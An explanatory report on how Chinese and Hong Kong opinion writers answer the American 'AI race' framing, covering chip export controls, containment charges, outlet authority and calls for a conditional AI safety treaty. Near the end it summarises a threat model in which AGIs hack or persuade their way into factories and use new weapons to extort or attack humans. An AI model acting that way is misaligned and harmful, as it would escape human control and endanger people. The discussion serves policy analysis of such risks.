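# How Chinese and Hong Kong Opinion Writers Answer the American Idea of an AI Race

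## Who writes, where, and what American claims they answer

Since January 2025, newspapers, magazines and Party journals in mainland China and Hong Kong have regularly published opinion articles answering the American idea that artificial intelligence (AI) is a race the United States must win against China. American politicians and technology companies spread this idea, and some of them also ask Beijing to cooperate on making AI safe. The writers include Party theorists, newspaper staff and university professors, and they differ a good deal in how seriously they take the danger in the technology itself.

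In its worst form, that danger is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or on its own. The articles also cover two other subjects, which take space from this one. The first is containment, the charge that American policy aims to hold back China's technological development. The second is technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run key technology without depending on a foreign government or company. How much space each subject gets depends on the writer, the outlet and the American claim the writer is answering.

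### The race, in American words

In July 2025 the Trump administration released its AI policy under the title "Winning the AI Race". The policy includes more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and take the economic and military benefits. The introduction compares the contest with the space race and ends by calling the plan a "roadmap to victory". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* summed up the thinking as "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor". This race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins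 and the other loses.

On 13 September 2026, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether he agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who had called the day before for the industry to slow down. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press report *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. The same report, which Chinese commentators could read, included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI and hoped that people in China would agree to a mutual slowing.

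The framing goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence and technology circles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea from there. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked the government to increase Pentagon spending on AI fivefold and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mentioned China more than thirty times in the proposals it sent the government for the action plan.

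Transformer's article argues a case as well as recounting history. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks it covers. But Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), also traced the "beat China" message largely to the industry.

The American idea of winning the race has changed. Under President Biden, as Transformer tells it, officials came to fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would gain a lead that nobody could ever close. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and define victory as a world that runs on American chips and software. A writer who answers this second claim can treat AI as a question of trade and never mention superhuman machines, which a writer who answers the fear about AGI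 has to address.

Sources disagree about whether China is racing too. Transformer points out that AI+, Beijing's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI, and that the state planning commission has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that "China very much sees it as a race". The two positions are not far apart, since a government can want to lead in cheap models and factory robots without betting on AGI. Still, a Chinese writer who presents winning as a purely American obsession would have to explain the State Council's target for 2030. The Chinese foreign ministry objects to "narratives of threat", which it says get in the way of governing AI.

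### Chip controls and the charge of containment

Many of the replies are about chips. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under these controls, suppliers need a licence to sell listed goods to foreign firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The controls also set technical limits on the chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Washington and Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded to each other. In October 2022 Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia then cut the rate at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions in China. Washington restricted those as well in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. A further rule extends American law to foreign factories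 that use American technology or equipment.

The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, says Washington wants to keep its lead while "slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". Washington cites Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use as a reason. Chinese writers dispute that motive, but their charge of containment rests on a stated American aim as well as on suspicion.

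People worried about AI safety also helped shape the chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware that trains it. Safety researchers drew attention to computing power in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI by anyone. By the essay's account, the concern narrowed to China after 2021. The essay probably overstates how directly the safety researchers influenced the Commerce Department, because Washington also had military reasons for the controls. But a Chinese sceptic can still point out that a measure first defended on safety grounds now keeps chips from Chinese laboratories.

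American policy has also changed repeatedly. Biden's last chip rule, of January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in May it withdrew Biden's rule. In August it approved H20 sales to China on condition that the American government received 15% of the proceeds. Some former American officials complained that the government was trading national security for money, and critics can easily turn that complaint into a claim that security was never the aim. In January 2026, new licensing made it possible again to sell the H200, another Nvidia chip, to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

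American policy changed direction again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) called it the latest step to limit the training of Chinese models on American hardware. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an American think tank's estimate that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

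### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against enemies. National security is *guojia anquan*, workplace safety is *shengchan anquan*, and the usual term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, can equally mean AI security. Xi Jinping used *anquan* in both senses in October 2018, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China must protect national security and ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable".

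The neighbouring word "controllable" (*kekong*) also has more than one meaning. Beijing wants a "secure and controllable" chip industry, in the Congressional Research Service's wording, where the word means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Applied to AI, it means that people can still stop the system. The opposite is *shikong* (失控), loss of control, the term in Chinese official texts for AI systems acting against human wishes when people can no longer stop or correct them.

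Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a writer can begin a paragraph with runaway machines and end it with American chips without any sense of having changed the subject. In August 2025 a commentary on a state broadcaster's social-media account called the H20 chip unsafe because it might contain a back door for a foreign power, not because of any risk of accidents. English translators have to pick one word each time, and their choice can make an article look more or less concerned with AI safety than the original was. Americans also blur the line, although English has separate words. The section of the White House plan that treats AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks as national security risks also orders checks of Chinese models for back doors and "malign foreign influence".

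### The outlets

State media are outlets that the Chinese state or the Communist Party owns or runs. They are not interchangeable, because a sentence that means little in a tabloid may be a signal in a Party journal.

| Outlet | Owner | Main readers | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* | Central Committee of the Communist Party | Party officials and theorists | Highest on doctrine; depends on who signs |
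| *People's Daily* | Central Committee | Officials and the general public | Highest among newspapers |
| *Global Times* | *People's Daily* | Mass readership in Chinese; foreigners in English | Moderate; often sharper than official statements |
| *China Daily* | The Party's publicity department | Foreign readers, diplomats | Moderate; the official line for export |
| *Beijing Review* | A Party-run foreign-language publishing group | Foreign readers | Low to moderate |
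| Yuyuan Tantian | China Media Group, the parent of the broadcaster CCTV | Social-media users; foreign officials and journalists | Varies; sometimes a channel for signals |
| *South China Morning Post* | Alibaba, a Chinese technology company | Hong Kong and international readers | None for Beijing |

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") appears twice a month and tells officials how to think about a subject. It often leads with a text by Xi, but it also carries articles by ministers, provincial leaders and academics. A professor's essay there shows what the Party's editors consider fit to print, but it is not a decision of the leadership. This distinction matters for *Qiushi*'s November 2026 article on an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. It is easier to overestimate the official weight of *Global Times*. Foreign journalists quote it constantly because it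 is blunt and publishes in English, but its editors write for effect, and the foreign ministry does not have to adopt what they say.

The account Yuyuan Tantian published the attack on the H20. It comments on trade and technology disputes in a chattier style than a ministry would use, and observers of US–China talks read it for hints of Beijing's position. Outsiders often cannot tell at the time whether a post is just commentary or precedes an official move, as some have.

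The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language daily founded in 1903, publishes a far wider range of opinion than state media, including mainland academics and Western critics of Beijing. Alibaba bought it in 2016 and promised to leave editorial decisions to the newsroom. The range of opinion still has limits. Hong Kong has been under a national security law since 2020, and Alibaba needs chips to build its own AI models. None of this shows that Alibaba influences the opinion pages, but it is relevant when an article there attacks export controls.

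### Whose opinion is it?

Within one newspaper, four kinds of text can carry an opinion on the AI race, and they commit different people.

An unsigned editorial gives the newspaper's position. In *People's Daily*, that position is close to the Party leadership's. The paper also uses collective pen names, such as "Zhong Sheng" for foreign affairs, to show that a commentary is more than the view of a single journalist. A *Global Times* editorial gives only that paper's position, which stays within the Party's limits but is not a statement of government policy.

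Staff commentary carries the name of an editor or columnist. In state media, the author's superiors approve the text, and the argument seldom differs much from the editorials. In the *South China Morning Post*, a columnist may contradict the paper's own editorial.

*Global Times* reporters build many articles around remarks by scholars at state universities and institutes such as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The scholars are responsible for their remarks, but the reporters choose whom to quote, what to ask and which remarks to print. A scholar quoted only on chips may therefore also have had something to say about losing control of AI.

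Guest articles come from outside the staff, and the newspaper usually adds that the views are the author's own. This is true of both the *South China Morning Post* and *China Daily*, but *China Daily*'s editors do not print guests who reject the Party's basic position, and its foreign guests tend to agree with Beijing already on the topic they write about.

### A scale for catastrophic risk

The articles fall into four groups according to the place that catastrophic AI risk has in them. All the sample sentences are invented.

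1. The writer leaves the risk out. Invented example: "Every chip that Washington withholds will only hasten the day when China no longer needs it."
2. The writer names it in passing. Invented example: "From online fraud to loss of control, AI brings many challenges, and developing countries deserve a say in the rules."
3. The writer grants the risk and turns it against containment. Invented example: "If these machines could escape human control, then shutting Chinese scientists out is the most dangerous policy of all."
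4. The writer makes it the main argument. Invented example: "Nobody knows how to control a system cleverer than its makers, so Beijing and Washington should both stop building one."

The grouping counts only mentions of catastrophic risk, not of job losses, deepfakes, biased algorithms or leaked data, however often the word *anquan* appears beside them. If an article's conclusion still stands without its sentences about catastrophe, the mention was in passing and the article belongs in the second group rather than the third. The third and fourth groups are harder to separate, because a writer who sincerely pleads for joint safety work may well complain about export controls too. The best guide is what the writer wants done. In the third group, the writer asks Washington to change course and asks little or nothing of Beijing, whereas in the fourth, the writer proposes something that would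 also bind Chinese developers.

The scale measures only what appears in the published text. A writer may fear extinction but not mention it because the commission was for 800 words on chips, or because an editor cut it. The third group is also not a label for propaganda. The Cairo Review essay, written from outside China, argues in much the same way that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American controls keep them from taking part. That argument may be right whatever the motives of the people who repeat it.

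## January 2025: the American chip rule answered as containment

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration announced a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. *Global Times* answered in an editorial on 15 January, and mainland newspapers have since repeated most of its arguments as American chip policy has changed.

### The rule and what became of it

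The controls of 2022 and 2023 already kept the best American chips out of China, so the new rule mainly concerned other countries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 allies could go on buying without limit. Most other countries could buy the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips each, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security agreement with Washington. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries under these caps, and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those that could buy none. Outside the caps, orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence, and a company that met strict security standards could buy as many as 320,000 over two years.

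The rule aimed to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips in third countries. It also restricted exports of the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

Washington's case for the rule gave Chinese critics two arguments to answer, one about catastrophic AI risk and one about commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) with the danger of misuse. American intelligence agencies had judged that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and the Bureau gave the example of a model, trained on biological or chemical data, that supplies instructions and then helps when something goes wrong. This opening argument does not mention machines escaping human control.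 The Bureau also cited a law that treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

Almost nobody had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration told its officials on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The same press release warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and letting American chips train Chinese models, so China gained little from the change.

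The Commerce Department at first only announced the withdrawal. It told GAO, which audits the government for Congress, that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new one removed it. The rule on rented chips did so in November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the new rule dropped the control on model weights. Washington thus gave up the part of Biden's rule that dealt most directly with dangerous models and extended the part that limits Chinese computing.

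### The editorial, claim by claim

Global Times' unsigned *Only by bidding farewell to zero-sum game, can Washington overcome strategic anxiety* (2025) starts from a speech Biden made on the day of the announcement, in which he said that China "will never surpass us". Its writers conclude that Washington is obsessed with measuring itself against China and has only itself to blame for its anxiety. They bring up the chip rule in the second paragraph, as a symptom of that anxiety.

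Biden's words partly support this diagnosis. But a government can be anxious about a rival and still be right about biological weapons, and the writers never discuss the reasons Washington gave. They come closest when they complain that Americans are "overstretching the concept of security", but they say this as much about cranes, drones and electric vehicles as about AI.

They then accuse Washington of zero-sum thinking ("you lose, I win"), which they compare to a fight between Roman gladiators. This fairly describes the race framing, since the rule did try to preserve an American lead by denying China computing power. They also say that China wants to surpass itself rather than replace the United States, but they leave out the State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

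The writers' best-supported claim is that the rule would harm American firms. They quote Nvidia and John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, who expected lasting damage to American competitiveness. Both had a commercial interest in chip sales, but the quotations reflect what the industry was saying that week. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". The Trump administration cited much the same harm when it dropped the rule.

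Nvidia described the rule as "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure", which suggests that it would mainly affect buyers elsewhere. The writers cite this as evidence that Washington is suppressing China, but it doesn't support the charge of containment. They also cite Tesla's 657,000 cars sold in China in 2024, 290 new Starbucks shops in one quarter, and 73,000 American companies operating in the country. These examples show that Americans make money in China, but they have nothing to do with AI chips.

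The editorial never mentions catastrophic AI risk, which puts it at level 1 of the scale. One sentence says that "global issues" need every country's cooperation, but it doesn't name any. The writers had little time and were more interested in Biden's speech than in the 41-page rule. They could still have challenged the safety argument by asking why, if the danger was non-experts with access to a capable model, the rule exempted models that anyone can download.

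### DeepSeek as proof

The editorial writers called China's progress "unstoppable" but gave no example from AI. One came later that month, when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that could not buy the best American chips, became famous for R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. Writers who had predicted that the chip controls would fail could now use R1 to argue that they had.

Global Times makes the full argument in *Will US export controls 'slow down' China's AI development?*, an editorial answering foreign reports from November 2026 of delays at Chinese laboratories. In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 reached strong results with far less computing than American models needed, and its V4 series and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, then closed much of the remaining gap. Global Times concludes that controls cannot hold China back and "only force out stronger internal momentum".

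The facts about R1 support the weaker conclusion that controls did not prevent a strong Chinese model. They do not show how good Chinese models would have been without controls. R1 also depended on American hardware. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, DeepSeek's engineers used Nvidia's H800, a less advanced chip, and got more out of it by improving how the chips share data. This shows what good engineers can do with second-best American chips, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would manage without any American chips.

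*Higher walls, stronger innovation*, a Global Times opinion article of June 2026, responds to American guidance against selling advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Its slogan is "pressure in, innovation out". The writer argues that China would hardly have made its recent breakthroughs if American chips had still flooded in, and quotes Xu Zhijun, a Huawei chairman, thanking the United States for the pressure. Read literally, this means the controls help China, so it is hard to see why Beijing should want them lifted.

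Both of these *Global Times* texts are at level 1. The later editorial mentions "alignment techniques", meaning methods for making models behave as their developers intend, but only in a list of things a strong AI industry needs, alongside data and engineering.

### China Daily on the revenue deal and on Silicon Valley

Neither of *China Daily*'s two main contributions to this argument comes from a foreign guest, and only one speaks for the paper.

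*Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) discusses the 15% revenue deal of August 2025, which covered Nvidia and its rival AMD. Chen Dingding is a professor of international relations at Jinan University in Guangzhou and president of the Intellisia Institute, where Chen Yingfan is a research fellow. They wrote as guests for a think tank attached to *China Daily*.

Their best point is that the deal was about revenue rather than reducing risk. Some former American officials have made a similar complaint. Their claim that the deal slows China's access to advanced hardware is less convincing, because the deal reopened sales of the H20. They also say that Washington limits access to TensorFlow and PyTorch, but anyone can download these AI programming tools for free.

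The article is more balanced than the *Global Times* pieces. Chen and Chen grant that the United States leads in basic research and chip manufacturing, but point to China's cheap models, such as R1, which reportedly cost 5 to 6 million dollars to train. They want "selective safeguards" and continued cooperation, and they ask both governments to draw red lines but describe only the American ones. Near the end they cite RAND, an American research institute, which said in a report that the arrival of AGI would make cooperation between the two countries necessary. They also mention threats that no country can contain alone, without naming them. Their conclusion rests on trade and research and would stand without this passage, so the article is at level 2, a mention in passing.

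In 2025 *Global Times* had warned that American firms would lose their Chinese customers. China Daily's *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026), an unsigned editorial of 30 March, instead describes American firms as customers for Chinese AI. Its main example is Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool and built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The editorial also says that eight of the ten most downloaded open-source models are Chinese, and concludes that "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' technology industries, is impossible and "a form of self-harm". It was responding partly to an American bill to ban government use of Chinese robots, and partly to the first general meeting in Beijing of a World Data Organization, which it promotes.

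The Cursor story is true, and more awkward for the company than the editorial suggests. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society in the United States, spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he recounts that Cursor claimed to have trained its new model itself, until it emerged that the company had adapted Kimi. But developers choose open-weight models largely because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so their popularity doesn't measure which country has the most capable system. An American official who worries about back doors could also take these facts as a reason for more restrictions, and the writers have no answer to that worry.

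The editorial, at level 1, also leaves out catastrophic AI risk. It mentions criminals and terrorists once, as people who might hijack the flow of information, and its governance proposals are about data and the gap between rich and poor countries.

### Did the controls backfire?

People who say the controls backfired may mean that the controls failed to keep Chinese models behind, or that they left China stronger than it would otherwise have been. Chinese newspapers often argue as if the second claim followed from the first.

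The first had good support through mid-2026. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and it shrank while Washington was tightening the controls. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the two countries' leading models were almost level.

To support the second claim, the *Global Times* article of June 2026 says that China met about 10% of its demand for AI chips in 2021 and 41% in 2026. Some Americans make the same case. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that the controls convinced Chinese firms they could no longer rely on American suppliers, and that Huawei gained most from this. Daniel Castro heads a Washington research institute partly funded by corporations. Unlike the *Global Times*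 writers, he concedes that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse technology.

But a rising domestic share is weak evidence of strength. If a country can no longer import chips, its own producers' share goes up even when the total supply is too small. Defence24 points to Beijing's national chip funds, which raised 22 billion dollars in 2014, 29 billion in 2019 and 47.5 billion in 2024. The chip controls of October 2022 cannot explain the first two funds, which came before them. Beijing has also chosen to keep American chips out. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary that suggest none had been sold. *Global Times* itself calls technological independence "a proactive strategic choice", which, if true, means American pressure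 can explain only part of it.

American defenders of the controls reply that clever engineering does not replace computing power at the frontier. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, told The Cipher Brief that developers need both. James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, explained that R1 and the controls can both be successes. Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing every year, which helps followers, but surpassing the best existing model takes more. On this view, a country with fewer chips can stay close behind for years without ever taking the lead.

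Evidence for the American side appeared at the end of 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, described possible delays at two leading laboratories. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, but a source said the new limits on rented computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The source said capacity inside China could not make up the difference.

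Kimi K3 is also weaker evidence that controls fail, because Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers. It was therefore using a gap in the controls that Washington closed only in November.

American companies also contributed to the delays by getting better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation hurts sooner because it slows updates to existing models, while losing rented chips hurts the large training runs behind a new flagship. VOA is funded by the American government, but Chinese business people said similar things. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, spoke of a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip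 restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. His online post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models circulated widely in the industry and then disappeared. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent had announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba had said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. That figure is a forecast made after the new rule, while Graylin's two to three months described models already released, so both may be right. Together with the delays, these figures suggest that the controls slow Chinese laboratories when Washington closes the gaps in them, but they don't show that the controls will keep China behind for good. The *Global Times* editorial that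 answered the Reuters report says that DeepSeek fully adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips for both training and running the model, which is a strong point if accurate. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the Western level.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had already rejected the simple version of the backfire claim, that pressure would automatically make China stronger. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview published by Guancha.cn in August, she agreed that the controls had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But she expected higher costs first and a push towards substitutes later, and warned that the gap could become permanent if Chinese firms merely duplicated each other's work or settled for poor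 copies. She also pointed out that Moonshot's own technical report places Kimi K3 behind the best closed American models.

Cai said more about dangerous AI than the newspaper writers did. Asked where the two countries could cooperate, she began with human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. She then proposed common methods for testing whether a model makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and whether AI agents depart from human objectives during a task. Such tests would apply to Chinese models as well, which is typical of level 4. But her main subject was competition, and she raised these dangers in answer to one of many questions. Her analysis of American policy does not depend on that answer, so the interview is at level 2.

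## Calls for a safety treaty in the South China Morning Post

Cai Cuihong proposed joint testing in one answer of a long interview, but guest writers in the *South China Morning Post* have devoted whole articles to cooperation on AI safety. One asked Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to sign a treaty. The writers include a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whose article appeared a month after Biden's chip rule.

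### Fu Ying's article

On 12 February 2025, the day after the AI Action Summit in Paris ended, the newspaper published "Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference" by Fu Ying. She is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and she founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The article is an edited version of a speech she gave at a side event of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister.

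Fu (2025) begins by saying that other countries had set up AI safety institutes, while China had set up a network, with government support, so that every interested body could take part. Her centre titled its copy of the English text *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*. Fu calls the network the AI Safety and Development Network in English, but its Chinese name puts "development" first.

She then describes what worries people in China. Some of the worries are about AI already at work in finance, healthcare and city management, where she sees an urgent need for regulation and technical solutions. Others are about the future, but she names no particular danger, such as engineered diseases or cyberattacks, and says only that China pays close attention to discussions of "the risks of generative AI". *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a record of her Paris remarks in Chinese and English published by her own centre,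 CISS, has "AGI risks" at this point. The newspaper's wording is milder, because the risks of generative AI include things as minor as chatbots that invent facts. Someone may have misread "AGI" as "generative AI".

Fu's only clear statement about catastrophe is in an anecdote. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, asked her in Beijing in 2019 how the Chinese saw AI safety. She answered that people should be able to keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

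She blames the United States for the lack of cooperation. "Consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" have poisoned the atmosphere, she writes, and the Chinese record uses the harsher phrase "blockade and suppression" (封锁和打压). She reasons that if people can control AI only when Washington and Beijing cooperate, whatever keeps them from cooperating is itself a danger, so she counts geopolitical interference as a safety concern. This is a fair inference, but she applies it to only one side. She complains that "some major countries" are closing platforms for cooperation, but accuses only the United States by name. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street Institute published to argue against signing any agreement, makes the opposite complaint, that Beijing sent non-technical representatives to the talks the Biden administration had launched.

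In Fu's account, China mostly offers steps it has already taken. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 British summit, and published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supports systems for testing and evaluating risks. It also led a July 2024 United Nations resolution on building countries' AI capacity, which more than 140 countries supported. None of these steps requires a Chinese company to stop developing a dangerous model.

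She suggests that the two countries should combine their strengths. American companies lead in frontier research and have enormous capital, while China leads in putting AI to use and has the factories and the market. She writes that, based on history, one would expect this combination to be the best path to safe AI, but she gives no historical example. She also doesn't explain why the combination, which would probably spread AI faster, would make it safer.

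The article belongs at level 3 of the scale. Fu accepts that the machines could win and uses this to argue against American restrictions, but she asks nothing new of Beijing. Elsewhere she has supported ideas that would bind both countries. Her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, completed after September 2025, describes a project on AI weapons that her centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington started in October 2019. The project's scholars want both countries to rule out AI attacks on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. But in the same essay she accuses the United States of letting "narrow self-interest" override the interests of humankind, and she makes no such criticism of China.

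### On stage with Yoshua Bengio

Fu was more candid in Paris than in print. Speaking on the panel about AI development in China, she said, "The Chinese move faster but it's full of problems", according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She added that "risky stuff occurs" when the pace is rapid, but gave no examples. The published article has only a bland sentence saying that risks and challenges have emerged. Her warning was also blunter in speech. In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a news report for the same paper, Zhao quotes her as afraid that "the probability of the machine winning will be high" if the countries prove incompatible.

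She sat next to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had led the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document, saying that the Chinese translation was about 400 pages and she hadn't finished it. She also teased him about the name "AI Safety Institute", saying that China had chosen the word "network" to stress collaboration and because there were already plenty of institutes. The BBC called the exchanges heated, while CISS described them as serious but good-humoured.

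They did disagree about open-source AI. Most Chinese companies publish their models, and Fu argued that this gives people a better chance of finding and fixing faults, whereas the secrecy of the American giants "makes people nervous". Bengio answered that criminals can misuse a model that anyone can download, though he conceded that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Both had a point. But if somebody finds a dangerous fault in a model that thousands of people have already copied, nobody can recall it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. Fu's article reports Bengio's objection and concession but doesn't address this difficulty.

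Fu told China Daily in an interview that AI is the product of the whole world's scientific progress and "should not be used to promote hegemony".

### From common rules to a treaty

A year before Fu's article, the newspaper published a commercial argument for cooperation by Jeffrey Wu, a director at the Hong Kong venture capital firm MindWorks Capital. *AI: US and China must rise above a zero-sum race* appeared in February 2024, after the Biden administration had proposed that American cloud companies collect detailed data on their customers. Wu found the image of a race compelling but too simple, and pointed out that 64% of leading AI research papers have co-authors from different countries. He expected the cloud proposal to make companies wary of sharing data and to split the industry into separate blocs, after which China would build up its own capabilities and find partners beyond American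 influence.

Wu wanted common rules for all countries, because companies could otherwise move to wherever the law was weakest. He was worried about dangers to ethics and privacy, and he compared AI with nuclear technology mainly to say that AI is harder to regulate. He did not propose a new body or inspections. His article is at level 1, and it shows that a writer could reject the idea of an AI race in the South China Morning Post without having catastrophe in mind.

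In May 2025, just after the United States and China agreed to cut their tariffs temporarily, a guest writer in the South China Morning Post called for an AI safety treaty. The writer argued that governments able to negotiate about trade could negotiate about AI too. The writer, who reposted the article online as Otto, was promoting an idea from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

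The article lists mass unemployment, terrorists with bioweapons and large cyberattacks among the risks of AGI, but treats loss of control as the worst. It quotes a paper by the AI researchers Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in which AGIs design new weapons, gain access to factories by hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to "extort or attack humans". The writer adds that even if people stay in control, each country may sabotage the other's AGI projects for fear of being dominated, which could lead to war.

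The treaty would work in stages:

- Xi and Trump sign it now, but at first it restricts nobody.
- A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, which would have to admit China, tests the most capable models.
- If the institutes find that a model comes too close to causing a global threat, the limits take effect. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes this step as a pause in AI development.
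- Governments make companies cooperate through their control of computing power.

The writer claims that the delay built into the treaty solves two problems. The first is that neither government wants to regulate alone, for fear of giving the other an advantage; a treaty would bind both at once. The second is that no one knows when AGI will arrive. Some company heads say two or three years and sceptics say ten, but a treaty that restricts nothing until the danger is near would do little harm if the sceptics are right. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues for signing early because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training, which would leave no time to negotiate.

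This is the clearest case of level 4 among the newspaper's guest articles. The treaty would restrict Chinese laboratories as much as American ones. The writer objects to American chip controls only in passing, and proposes replacing them with controls that both sides accept.

### Middle powers and a global compact

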